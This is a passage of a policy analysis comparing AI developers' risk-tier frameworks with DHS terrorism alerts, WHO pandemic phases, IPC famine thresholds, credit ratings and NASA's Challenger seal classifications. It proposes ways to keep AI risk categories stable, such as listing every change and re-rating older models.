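In September 2003, DHS decided internally to raise the alert level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". Tom Ridge, then its secretary, said the country was now safer, so orange should be harder to reach. This was semantic drift, since orange now required more evidence than it had a year earlier. The new standard lasted less than two years. After the London bombings of July 2005, DHS raised the level to orange for public transport, although Ridge's successor said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States.

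The national level never fell below yellow, so the government never used the two lowest colours. It rose to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004, for 10 to 30 days each time. Later alerts covered particular industries and tended to last longer. One for financial companies lasted 101 days, and one for aviation began in August 2006 and was still in place when DHS abolished the scale in April 2011.

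When DHS ended the financial alert in November 2004, it explained that the companies now had permanent protections they had lacked in August. That was a sensible reason to lower the level, but it meant that the colour reflected both the threat and the defences. Someone who saw the level fall to yellow couldn't tell whether terrorists had become less interested in banks or the banks were better protected.

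### When the consequence sets the colour

In February 2003, three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the government lowered the level from orange to yellow. The government cited a review of the intelligence and the end of the Muslim pilgrimage season. But an anonymous official told the press that the administration wanted to be able to raise the level when the war began without going to red, which "involves shutting down public facilities". If so, the measures required at red influenced the choice of colour. Williams and Freund described the same pressure on AI developers.

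At the lower levels, the scale prompted too little action. The directive required federal agencies to plan their own protective measures and left states, cities and companies free to ignore the scale. The scale's designers expected its users to spend a year working out what they would do at each level, but Shapiro and Cohen report that agencies and localities had more pressing work and never wrote these plans in the intended form. Most federal agencies that answered GAO's questionnaire kept security high whatever the colour, so a move to orange changed little for them.

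The public got even less to act on. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a web page from that August, put the country at yellow and all flights at orange. DHS asked everyone to prepare an emergency kit, make a plan, stay informed and report anything suspicious, which would have been equally reasonable advice at green.

In a poll from March 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current alert level. But in polls around that time, only 57% found the system useful, and 9% had changed their routines because of an alert. By August 2004, 40% thought politics at least partly explained increases in the level. They had some grounds for suspicion, since research on presidential approval found that terrorism warnings raised President Bush's ratings by almost three percentage points. That finding shows that the alerts were politically useful, but not that the government issued them for that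 reason.

### The 2009 review and the replacement

In 2009, a task force reviewed the colour-coded alert system for DHS. It found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst (Government Executive, *Task force proposes new three-level alert system*, 2009). The members split evenly over whether to keep the colours.

According to the minutes in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force thought the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services and other institutions, which had built up detailed plans in regular contact with DHS. The same label therefore worked better for people who had agreed on how to respond to it than for people who saw only a colour.

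Another central weakness, according to a summary of the report on the homeland security website Security Debrief, was that the alert level went up more easily than it came down. Officials would be blamed for lowering it just before an attack, but not for keeping it at orange for another month. To make the level easier to lower, the task force proposed a three-level scale that would return automatically to the lowest level, "guarded", within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified staying higher. It also asked DHS to write criteria for issuing an alert, seven years after the scale began.

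DHS dropped the permanent scale in April 2011. In DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Public Guide* (2011), an "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert has an expiry date and, where possible, recommends steps to take. "Elevated" had been the name for yellow, the level in force for most of the previous nine years, but it now meant that something unusual was happening.

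The new system avoided constant alarm, but for years it issued no alerts. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis, described it as "silent since its inception" and judged both it and its predecessor ineffective. In December 2015, DHS added a third product, the bulletin. ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015), a notice from an association of state drinking-water officials, explains that bulletins describe general trends that don't meet the threshold for either alert. In June 2025, for example, DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of a "heightened threat environment" because of the conflict with Iran.

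DHS had therefore brought back a general warning below its defined thresholds, much as Google DeepMind added a tracked level below its critical ones. Officials evidently wanted to be able to express concern when they knew of no specific threat, and without a level for that, they face pressure to use the higher ones. The June 2025 bulletin did at least expire after three months.

### What counted as a pandemic in 2009

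On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 6, meaning a pandemic, for a new H1N1 influenza virus often called swine flu. The phase depended on how far the virus had spread, not on how ill it made people.

Many people had good reason to think otherwise, because since 2003 the top of WHO's page on pandemic preparedness had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO deleted those words without announcing or explaining the change. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe. WHO replied that it had corrected a description and that the definition had not changed.

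Doshi argues in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* that both accounts are partly wrong. WHO could not have changed its formal definition of pandemic influenza because it had never written one. Its guidelines, issued over ten years, defined only the pandemic phases. WHO had also played down the deleted sentence by saying it was on its website "for some months", when it had headed the page for more than six years.

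But the criteria for the phases did change. Doshi notes that under the 2005 guidelines a pandemic virus had to be a new subtype, which the 2009 virus was not. The 2009 guidelines also accepted a new "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from existing ones. This change affected whether the 2009 virus qualified, but fewer people looked at the guidelines than at the web page critics were arguing about.

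### A threshold for spread and a response to severity

Declaring phase 6 was expensive because it triggered national pandemic plans and activated contracts that some governments had signed to buy vaccine. Critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich manufacturers. In June 2010, the medical journal BMJ reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who had worked on WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. Similar conflicts of interest also matter in the history of credit ratings.

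WHO asked an independent committee to review its response. The committee's report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision. If anything, WHO had waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. But the committee also concluded that WHO had "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition" by editing its website without announcing the change, and had made matters worse by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over.

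The committee defended defining a pandemic by its spread, and early evidence helps explain why. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. Without knowing how many milder cases there had been, nobody could tell how dangerous the virus was to an average person. The committee noted that severity remained very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine. If WHO had required proof of severity, its declaration would probably have come too late to be useful.

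Doshi objects that governments plan for pandemics separately from ordinary winter flu because they expect pandemics to be worse. If the label also covers mild disease, they have little reason to respond differently. Planners had also prepared with another virus in mind, H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people.

These positions are compatible if we separate spread from severity. WHO based its threshold on spread, which it could establish early, but governments had tied that threshold to a response designed for a severe disease. The committee recommended keeping the definition and measuring severity separately, with numerical definitions of words such as "mild" and "severe" and a statement of confidence. WHO had considered a severity index in 2009 but found it too complicated. Similarly, AI capability thresholds describe what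 a model can do but don't establish how much harm it will cause.

The committee also criticised the scale for having "more stages than differentiated responses". OpenAI gave much the same reason for removing its Low and Medium tiers. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general in 2009, told the committee that the steps were meant to raise preparedness gradually "without inciting undue public alarm" but had done the opposite.

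### After the phases

In 2013, WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four and advised countries to act on their own risk assessments rather than the global phase. This weakened the link between the phase and countries' responses. A country with few cases no longer had to follow a plan because of outbreaks elsewhere, but outsiders could infer less from the global phase about what any government would do.

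By 2020, WHO's main formal alarm was the "public health emergency of international concern", which it could either declare or not. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports that WHO's advisers were divided over COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 because they had limited information about how severe it was and how easily it spread. WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria on 22 January. The delay came from the standard of proof, since the definition did not change that week. WHO began calling COVID-19 a pandemic that March, but the word had no legal effect under its regulations.

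Countries amended those regulations in 2024 to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which has applied in most countries since September 2025. It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, exceeding the capacity of health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, and that calls for rapid international action. The definition therefore now includes severity, at least through its effects. A "high risk" of each of these effects is also enough, so WHO can act before they occur. The text gives no probability for "high risk", so advisers could again disagree about the label even if they agreed on every fact.

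### Famine by numbers

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system run by United Nations agencies, aid organisations and other partners, defines its categories much more precisely. It classifies an area as in Famine when the area passes three thresholds.

| What analysts measure | Threshold for Famine |
|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | At least 20% |
| Children under five with acute malnutrition | At least 30% by weight for height, or 15% by arm circumference |
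| Deaths from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease | At least 2 per 10,000 people per day |

The IPC also specifies how much evidence a classification needs. Analysts can classify a Famine outright if they have good data showing that an area has passed all three thresholds. If they have clear evidence for only two, but judge from other information that the area has probably passed the third, they can classify "Famine with reasonable evidence". The Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts, checks such findings before the IPC publishes them.

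On 22 August 2025, the IPC reported Famine with reasonable evidence in the part of the Gaza Strip that includes Gaza City. Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% to reach it. The IPC replied that the two thresholds applied to different measurements. The 15% threshold for arm circumference was already in its rules, and it had used that measure in other crises.

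In the first half of July, arm measurements found acute malnutrition in 16.5% of young children in Gaza City. That was above the 15% threshold for arm circumference but far below the 30% threshold for weight for height, so whether the city passed depended on which threshold applied. Aid workers often use arm circumference in wars because it requires only a measuring tape, while weight for height requires scales, a height board and more time with each child. The two methods identify partly different children, and the relationship between their results varies between populations, so no fixed conversion can show what weight for height would have found in Gaza City.

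The IPC had published the lower figure before the war, so the accusation that it moved the threshold was wrong. A narrower but stronger criticism is that having two measures with different thresholds gives analysts some discretion, since an area might meet one threshold but not the other. The death rate was also disputed. Recorded deaths from hunger were well below the threshold, but the committee believed that many deaths went unrecorded, so it inferred the true rate partly from other evidence. Readers could reasonably disagree with that inference, but they could see from the words "with reasonable evidence" that the committee had made one.

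This argument was much easier to settle than the one about WHO's website because it concerned fixed numbers. Israel could state exactly which figure it objected to, and anyone could look up whether that figure was new. If someone had objected to DHS's "significant risk", there would have been no comparable figure to check.

Even with numeric thresholds, analysts still have to make choices, such as where to draw the boundary of an area. Suppose that 25% of the 100,000 people in a town have an extreme lack of food, as do 10% of the 300,000 people in the surrounding countryside. The town passes the 20% threshold if analysts assess it alone. If they combine it with the countryside, the share falls to about 14% (55,000 of 400,000 people) and the area doesn't pass, although people are just as hungry. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to average a model's scores over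 many tasks or look at the most dangerous task separately.

The need for data can also delay a finding of famine. A government or armed group that keeps survey teams out makes it harder to show that an area has crossed the thresholds. Aid agencies often cite estimates that roughly half of the about 260,000 people who died in Somalia's crisis were already dead when the United Nations declared famine there in July 2011. The IPC tells governments to act well before Phase 5.

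An IPC classification doesn't oblige anyone to send food or stop fighting. The IPC has the most exact definition of the three scales, but that precision doesn't make its ratings binding. It has lowered its ratings, though. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in Famine.

### Do repeated alerts wear people out?

The history of colour-coded terrorism alerts seems to support the idea that people stop responding to repeated alarms, often called the "cry wolf" effect. When the level first went to orange in September 2002, police in Phoenix, Arizona, moved to 12-hour shifts, but they did nothing as drastic for later alerts. Utah raised its own level for the first orange alert but stayed at yellow for the next ones.

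Other things also changed. Utah's officials complained about the lack of specific information, and the federal government repaid only part of the cost of responding. Instead of suffering from fatigue, officials in Phoenix and Utah may have sensibly concluded that an orange alert contained little information about their own areas.

Weather warnings provide better evidence, because they are frequent and researchers can check afterwards whether the storm arrived. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected where the record was one standard deviation worse, a fairly typical difference between areas. Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from casualties and didn't observe who took shelter.

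Dow and Cutter found much less of an effect in *Crying Wolf* (1998). They surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 led to evacuation orders within a couple of months of each other. Some people had left home for a storm that missed them, but this had little influence on whether they left the next time. Many residents judged the risk for themselves from forecasts and other sources rather than relying on the official order.

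*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) helps to reconcile these results. Volunteers decided whether to treat roads against ice, and some received advice with more false alarms than others. Those who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less, but the effect was modest, and a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. People seem to tolerate false alarms fairly well if they can see how likely the danger was.

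Terrorism alerts were harder for the public to judge than hurricane warnings. When a hurricane turns away, residents can still see that the storm was real. As Shapiro and Cohen point out, a quiet month after an orange alert might mean that the alert had prevented an attack or that nobody had planned one. Precautionary AI ratings have the same problem. If no one misuses a model that its developer rated High, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Outsiders will rarely learn from events whether such a rating was right, so it is more useful for the developer to publish the evidence behind it.

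The research is also about separate warnings that end. It provides less evidence about a level that stays in place for years, as yellow did, which is closer to the situation of an AI company that rates every new leading model High.

### How far the comparison goes

DHS, WHO and the IPC rate dangers they did not create. An AI developer rates its own product, decides how to test it and earns money if it can release it. Public bodies have interests too, as the polls about terrorism alerts suggest, but they do not sell what they rate. The developer also has an advantage, since it can retrain a model or keep it inside the company, while WHO could not alter the influenza virus.

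The audiences also differ. DHS had to persuade cities, companies and the public to take costly measures that it couldn't order, and much of its trouble came from their distrust. When OpenAI puts a model in a tier, OpenAI itself has to add the safeguards, so it could tie the label to the response much more tightly than DHS could. It would also have fewer excuses if it failed to act.

Terrorism alerts and AI risk ratings also need to be lowered for different reasons. The danger behind a terrorism alert usually passes, so it makes sense for the alert to expire after 15 days unless someone renews it. A model's ability to help build a weapon would still be there after 15 days, so if an AI rating expired automatically, the developer might drop safeguards that were still needed. Requiring the developer to repeat its tests by a set date would not carry that risk.

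## What happened to credit ratings and Space Shuttle safety classes

Credit rating agencies earn fees from the companies they rate, and NASA needed its Space Shuttle parts to pass safety reviews to keep to its launch schedule. Like AI developers, both had something to lose from a severe rating.

### What a credit grade claims

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to default, or miss payments it owes. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three largest agencies, uses 21 grades from AAA down to C, and each step between grades is called a notch. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". Some investors are allowed to buy only highly rated debt, so a grade also affects who can lend to the borrower.

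Rating agencies present their grades mainly as a ranking and don't promise a default rate for each one. But anyone can count how many borrowers in a grade default each year. Suppose 1,000 companies have a certain grade and 20 of them default in a normal year. If the agency relaxes its standard and the default rate rises from 2% to 3%, about 30 will default. Chance alone usually moves the count by only four or five, so the change would be noticeable within a few years. Recessions complicate this because they raise defaults in every grade.

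The check works worst for the highest ratings. AAA borrowers almost never default, so several years without a default are nearly as likely under a loose standard as under a strict one.

### Triple-A mortgage securities

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and cut each bundle into slices. Losses fell on the lowest slices first. If the top slice made up 80% of a bundle, that slice's owners lost nothing until losses passed 20% of the bundle, so it could be safe even when the loans were risky. Agencies typically gave AAA ratings to between 80% and 95% of a bundle of subprime or similarly risky loans.

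The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private-sector American companies had that rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A downgrade isn't a default, so this figure doesn't show how many investors lost money.

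The earlier record gave little warning because the securities all depended on house prices. Nearly all of them paid while prices rose, whether the agencies had been strict or lax, and they failed together when prices fell across the country. Thousands of securities therefore provided much less evidence about the ratings than thousands of unrelated companies would have.

A U.S. Senate inquiry blamed money, finding that the three largest agencies had increased their annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. Internal emails showed that agency staff knew their ratings would not "hold" and delayed tougher criteria, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*. Moody's described an honest mistake. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, Weill (2010) told the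 crisis commission that in early 2007 the company had believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection. Both accounts may be true of different people. The commission blamed both flawed computer models and pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings.

### Shopping and catering

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an equal chance of rating a bond one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high. If the issuer sees all three opinions and pays only for the best one, the published rating will be two thirds of a notch too high on average. Economists call this rating shopping. Among securities built out of other mortgage securities, slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as we would expect if their issuers had paid for only the most generous rating.

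In catering, the agency itself adjusts its ratings to suit the borrower. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, isolated this effect by studying loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a downgrade from A to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. An agency that cared only about default risk would ignore that difference.

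The agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when a downgrade would cost more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade fell from roughly 2.6% per quarter to 1.9%. The effect was stronger for an agency's more profitable clients. Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, since Herpfer and Maturana followed the same borrowers after those borrowers had chosen their agencies. They also found the same reluctance to downgrade companies hit by a collapse in commodity prices, which those companies could hardly have hidden. The pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after legal settlements in which the agencies recommitted to impartial ratings.

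### Company ratings that became stricter

Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014) found in *Have rating agencies become more conservative?* that ratings of American companies became about three notches stricter between 1985 and 2009. A company that earned AAA in 1985 would have received only AA- in 2009 with the same finances. Fees therefore can't be the only influence on ratings, since they should have made ratings looser everywhere.

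They first estimated how S&P's ratings depended on features such as a company's debt, profits, size and share-price risk. They then measured how much the average rating changed each year after allowing for those features. A company whose features stayed the same had lost about one notch by 1995 and two by 2001.

Baghai and colleagues found that default rates had declined within grades, which suggests that the same letters had come to stand for safer companies. If ratings had become stricter only to keep up with a riskier world, the meaning of each grade would have stayed constant. This finding comes from the published version of their work. In a 2011 version, they could draw no firm conclusion from default rates, because the business cycle caused most of the variation.

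Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found a more complicated pattern.

| Grades | 1985–2002 | 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 1.1 notches stricter | 1.3 notches stricter |
| Speculative grade | 0.6 notches looser | 1 notch stricter |

Before 2002, most of the growth in the number of rated companies came from speculative borrowers seeking their first rating. Alp suggests that agencies were more generous to these borrowers because they wanted to win their business. The shift in 2002 came after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors and Congress were criticising the agencies for missing the danger.

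The finding that rating standards tightened is open to dispute, because little of the tightening remains when researchers measure each company's risk relative to the average company of its time. AI frameworks involve a similar choice between a fixed and a moving baseline, and that choice can determine whether a standard appears to have changed.

Charging issuers for ratings doesn't determine whether standards become looser or stricter. *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2022) suggests that dominant agencies may be stricter with companies because they have more reputation to lose, although this may also produce more false warnings. *Blessing or Curse?* (2026) reports that in China, where issuers also pay, ratings became 1.73 notches looser between 2006 and 2020, and that the companies that benefited later had a higher risk of default.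 Ratings seem to be loosest where the product is new, business is growing quickly and there has not yet been an embarrassing failure. AI models fit that description better than the bonds of old industrial companies do.

### How NASA classed the Shuttle's seals

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

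NASA sorted Space Shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, listed five classes.

| Criticality | What failure could cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or the vehicle |
| 1R | The same, but only if the backup fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | The same, but only if the backup fails too |
| 3 | Anything less serious |

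In November 1980, NASA classed the joint as 1R. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the booster passed about 40% of its expected maximum, because the joint then bent open and the second ring might lose contact. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told investigators that he would have classed a part with that description as 1.

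After more tests, NASA changed the joint's class to 1 in December 1982. The joint now failed a rule that a single failure in a part must not cause disaster, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using it. An official signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two Shuttle managers said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection.

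NASA waived the main consequence of the new label, and many managers still believed the second ring would work as a backup unless the parts happened to fit together unusually badly. Someone who saw only the label would therefore have overestimated how cautious NASA had become. Most problem reports still listed the joint as 1R, and one tracking system did so more than five weeks after the accident.

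### How damage became acceptable

The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. Once it did, NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, began to set limits on how much damage they would tolerate.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
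| February 1984 | Damage to first rings in two joints | Fly on, because erosion should not exceed 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed first rings, and heat had reached a second ring | "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had lost 0.032 | A formal bar on launches, then a waiver for each flight |

Some evidence supported the 1984 limit. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed, but that was only about 5% more than the predicted maximum. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. After the accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, compared this figure with the worst damage so far to that type of joint, 0.053 inches, and described a margin of two and a half times. The size of the margin depended on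 whether one used the predicted maximum or past experience.

The April 1985 damage was in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, and far exceeded what the engineers' model allowed. Mulloy imposed the bar on launches that July and waived it for one flight after another. He explained that the bar required managers to check before each flight that new damage was within their experience. But their experience grew with every damaged flight, so the check became easier to pass. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next.

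In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the unsolved problem as closed in its tracking system. When the commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had written the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry an error.

### Vaughan's explanation and an objection

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on years of research in NASA's records to argue that managers had mostly followed safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to protect the schedule. Engineers noticed a departure from what the design predicted, analysed it, found a reason to accept it and recorded the decision. The next group then started from that decision. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She also considered the waivers less alarming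 than they sound, because every Criticality 1 part needed one.

Vaughan also argued that the warnings looked much weaker at the time than they do now. The flight record gives this some support. After ring damage on three flights in a row in 1984, the next two flights had none. A manager could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the problem came and went without getting worse.

Her second idea, structural secrecy, is that an organisation can hide a danger from its own leaders without anyone meaning to. In February 1985, Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis of the seal problem that cold made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it was one chart with no mention of temperature. Marshall also never told senior officials about the bar on launches. The commission wrote that one of them, Jesse Moore, "was not being intentionally deceived" but was obviously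 misled.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that this kind of explanation substitutes culture for power. His objection is serious because the engineers closest to the seal had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in writing of a catastrophe and "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling told others on the seal team that the company should stop shipping motors. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes how Thiokol's engineers warned against launching in the cold the night before the accident, and how company executives and Marshall managers overruled them. The executives and managers who found the risk acceptable were also responsible for the schedule.

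The record fits Vaughan's account better for the early limits, which engineers set openly and with test results, and Perrow's better for the last months, when written warnings were met with delay and a request to close the file. Structural secrecy holds up fairly well against the objection, since it explains why those warnings went no higher. But Vaughan studied NASA after a disaster. NASA must also have accepted many anomalies in other shuttle parts that never hurt anyone, so accepting an anomaly is not in itself a sign of danger.

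### Telling the two mechanisms apart in an AI framework

An AI developer's categories could drift in either of these ways. Staff might place a model in a convenient tier because the correct one would delay a release, or they might sincerely come to see an ability as less dangerous after several models with it have caused no visible harm. The published verdicts could look identical, and Zhu's finding that developers describe weakenings less clearly fits both cases, but other evidence would differ between them.

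| Evidence | If convenience is the cause | If sincere reinterpretation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' private estimates | More worrying than the published rating | About the same as the published rating |
| The response to a tier becomes cheaper | More models enter the tier | No change |
| Timing of a looser limit | Shortly before a release that the old limit would delay | After several uneventful releases, whatever is due next |
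| Staff judge an old model's results again, with nothing at stake | They reach the original verdict | They find the model less dangerous than before |

The second row is similar to the test that Herpfer and Maturana applied to credit ratings. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically faster AI research is one rough case. Anthropic never announced that it had crossed the threshold while crossing it required very costly security, but did so nine months after turning that security into a recommendation for the industry. We would expect this if convenience influenced the decision, but the threshold's definition had also changed and AI research had sped up, so this case alone can't show which of these led to the announcement.

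OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence to the contrary. The company held back much of its work with the model when it could not yet rule out the Critical tier. A company looking for the most convenient tier would have waited for firmer evidence before restricting that work.

The closest parallel to NASA's sincere reinterpretation of its erosion limits is Google DeepMind's rule that lets staff update an alert threshold after a model reaches it. One such update could easily be right, but a series of them would be more worrying if each was justified mainly by the previous model having caused no trouble. An outsider would need the date of each update and the reason for it to distinguish a sound update from this pattern.

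### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers could detect drift in credit ratings because companies default every year. NASA had far fewer cases, but it recovered almost all its boosters and could measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch. Even these few flights showed that damage was more common in the cold. On the night before Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

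No AI catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe has happened, so nobody can make a similar count of how often each tier leads to one. Developers can count lesser failures, such as successful jailbreaks, but these are a less direct guide than a half-burnt seal, because nobody knows how many of them would produce a disaster. AI models also change more than the Shuttle's joint, which stayed much the same over five years of flights. A new model can behave differently from the one before it, so the old model's good record may be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

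Bond investors can also demand a different interest rate when they think a rating is wrong, an option that people watching AI lack. Yet even with money at stake, lenders and investors corrected for only part of the drift in ratings. Alp found that bond markets offset roughly a third of the effect of tighter ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged more for loans on which the agencies had a stronger reason to avoid a downgrade, although the funds that later bought those loans were less alert to the problem.

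## Ways to keep categories tied to decisions and checkable evidence

Some measures could help keep the meaning of AI risk tiers stable, even though nobody can check a tier by counting catastrophes. Each measure protects different parts of a category.

| Measure | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| A list of every material change | Any part that the framework's text describes |
| Ratings that name the framework's version | The label |
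| Rating old models again | The definition, test and standard of proof |
| Thresholds derived from a tolerable risk | The definition |
| A required safeguard for each level of danger | The consequence |
| Outside review | The test and standard of proof |
| One measurement shared by all companies | The definition and test |

### A list of every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction. Existing laws require only an explanation, and one general paragraph may be enough to comply.

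When Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its AI research threshold, for instance, it also replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates". An entry in the list would record that the definition no longer includes an example or a dated baseline, and that the threshold might now be harder to reach.

A redline shows every edit, so Zhu thinks it would meet the duty automatically. But a redline doesn't distinguish a dropped commitment from a punctuation fix, and it may not make the direction of a change clear. The redline of Anthropic's version 3.1 didn't show the direction of two of its five material changes. A redline would also help little with a complete rewrite, because it would mark nearly every line. For a rewrite, a developer could use Zhu's method and trace what happened to each old commitment. This is manageable because the largest revision Zhu traced had 86 material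 changes, and the people who wrote the new text already know most of them.

A company could evade the duty by calling a looser threshold a clarification and leaving it off the list. It could also bury the important changes among hundreds of trivial ones. Publishing the list and the redline together would make both tactics harder, because readers could use the redline to look for omissions and the list to find what matters. The EU's AI Office already receives each full version, so it could also check for omissions and calculate a silent revision rate for every company that signed the code.

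The duty wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's decision about what a High rating required of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the framework's text didn't change. Companies could extend the list to tests and official interpretations, but this would work only when they realise they have adopted a new interpretation.

### Ratings that name their version

A rating is easier to interpret if it comes with the framework version, the date and the standard of proof. OpenAI could write, for example, "High for biology, Preparedness Framework version 2, not ruled out, September 2026". This would add one line per rating and show readers whether the company had found the ability or just had not ruled it out.

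Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, so Zhu stored each file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If developers printed the hash next to the version number, readers could check that they had the right text.

Zhu also asks researchers who grade frameworks to name the version they graded and to grade again after each revision. Otherwise their scores may measure promises the company no longer makes. An auditor who reads only the current text applies a standard that includes every earlier unannounced change.

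Naming the version doesn't stop a company from loosening a tier, but it tells readers which text to compare.

### Rating old models again

After changing a threshold, a developer can rate its earlier models under the new definition and its new models under the old one. For example, if a company raises its threshold for High from 50 to 65 on a 100-point test at the start of 2026, it can rate its earlier models against 65 and its later models against 50.

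| Model | Year | Score | Old threshold (50) | New threshold (65) | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 35 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| B | 2025 | 55 | High | Below High | High |
| C | 2026 | 60 | High | Below High | Below High |
| D | 2026 | 70 | High | High | High |

In the published ratings, model C looks less dangerous than model B, although it scored five points higher. One model is High in each year, so there also seems to have been no progress. But under the old threshold, the number of High models rises from one to two, and under the new threshold it rises from none to one. Either way, progress added one High model, and the new text removed one:

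change in published ratings = progress + effect of the new text = 1 − 1 = 0.

The two thresholds can give different answers. If model C had also scored 70, there would be one more High model in 2026 than in 2025 under the old threshold, but two more under the new one. Both answers are correct, so the company should publish both columns.

Reassessing older models under a new definition takes little work if only the pass mark has moved. If the definition requires a new laboratory trial, reassessment is expensive, and a company might reasonably cover only its last one or two models. Outsiders should be able to see the evidence, because the company might judge an old model generously to make the new threshold look harmless.

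Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a good candidate for reassessing a model under a new definition. The company's February 2026 verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 and its November verdict used different definitions. A verdict on Opus 4.6 under the July definition, even an uncertain one, would have given readers a baseline for measuring the change.

### Reference tests and reference cases

Exam designers have a similar problem when they write a new exam, and they often solve it by reusing some old questions. Suppose students taking the old exam and students taking the new one both average 12 out of 20 on the shared questions, but the first group averages 60 marks overall and the second averages 54. The groups seem equally able, so the new exam is probably about six marks harder, and 54 on it is worth roughly 60 on the old one.

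AI developers can keep some old tasks in each new test or give the new test to an older model. Irregular took the second approach, giving Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same hacking challenges. Astra scored much higher, which shows a large gain whether or not one accepts OpenAI's tiers.

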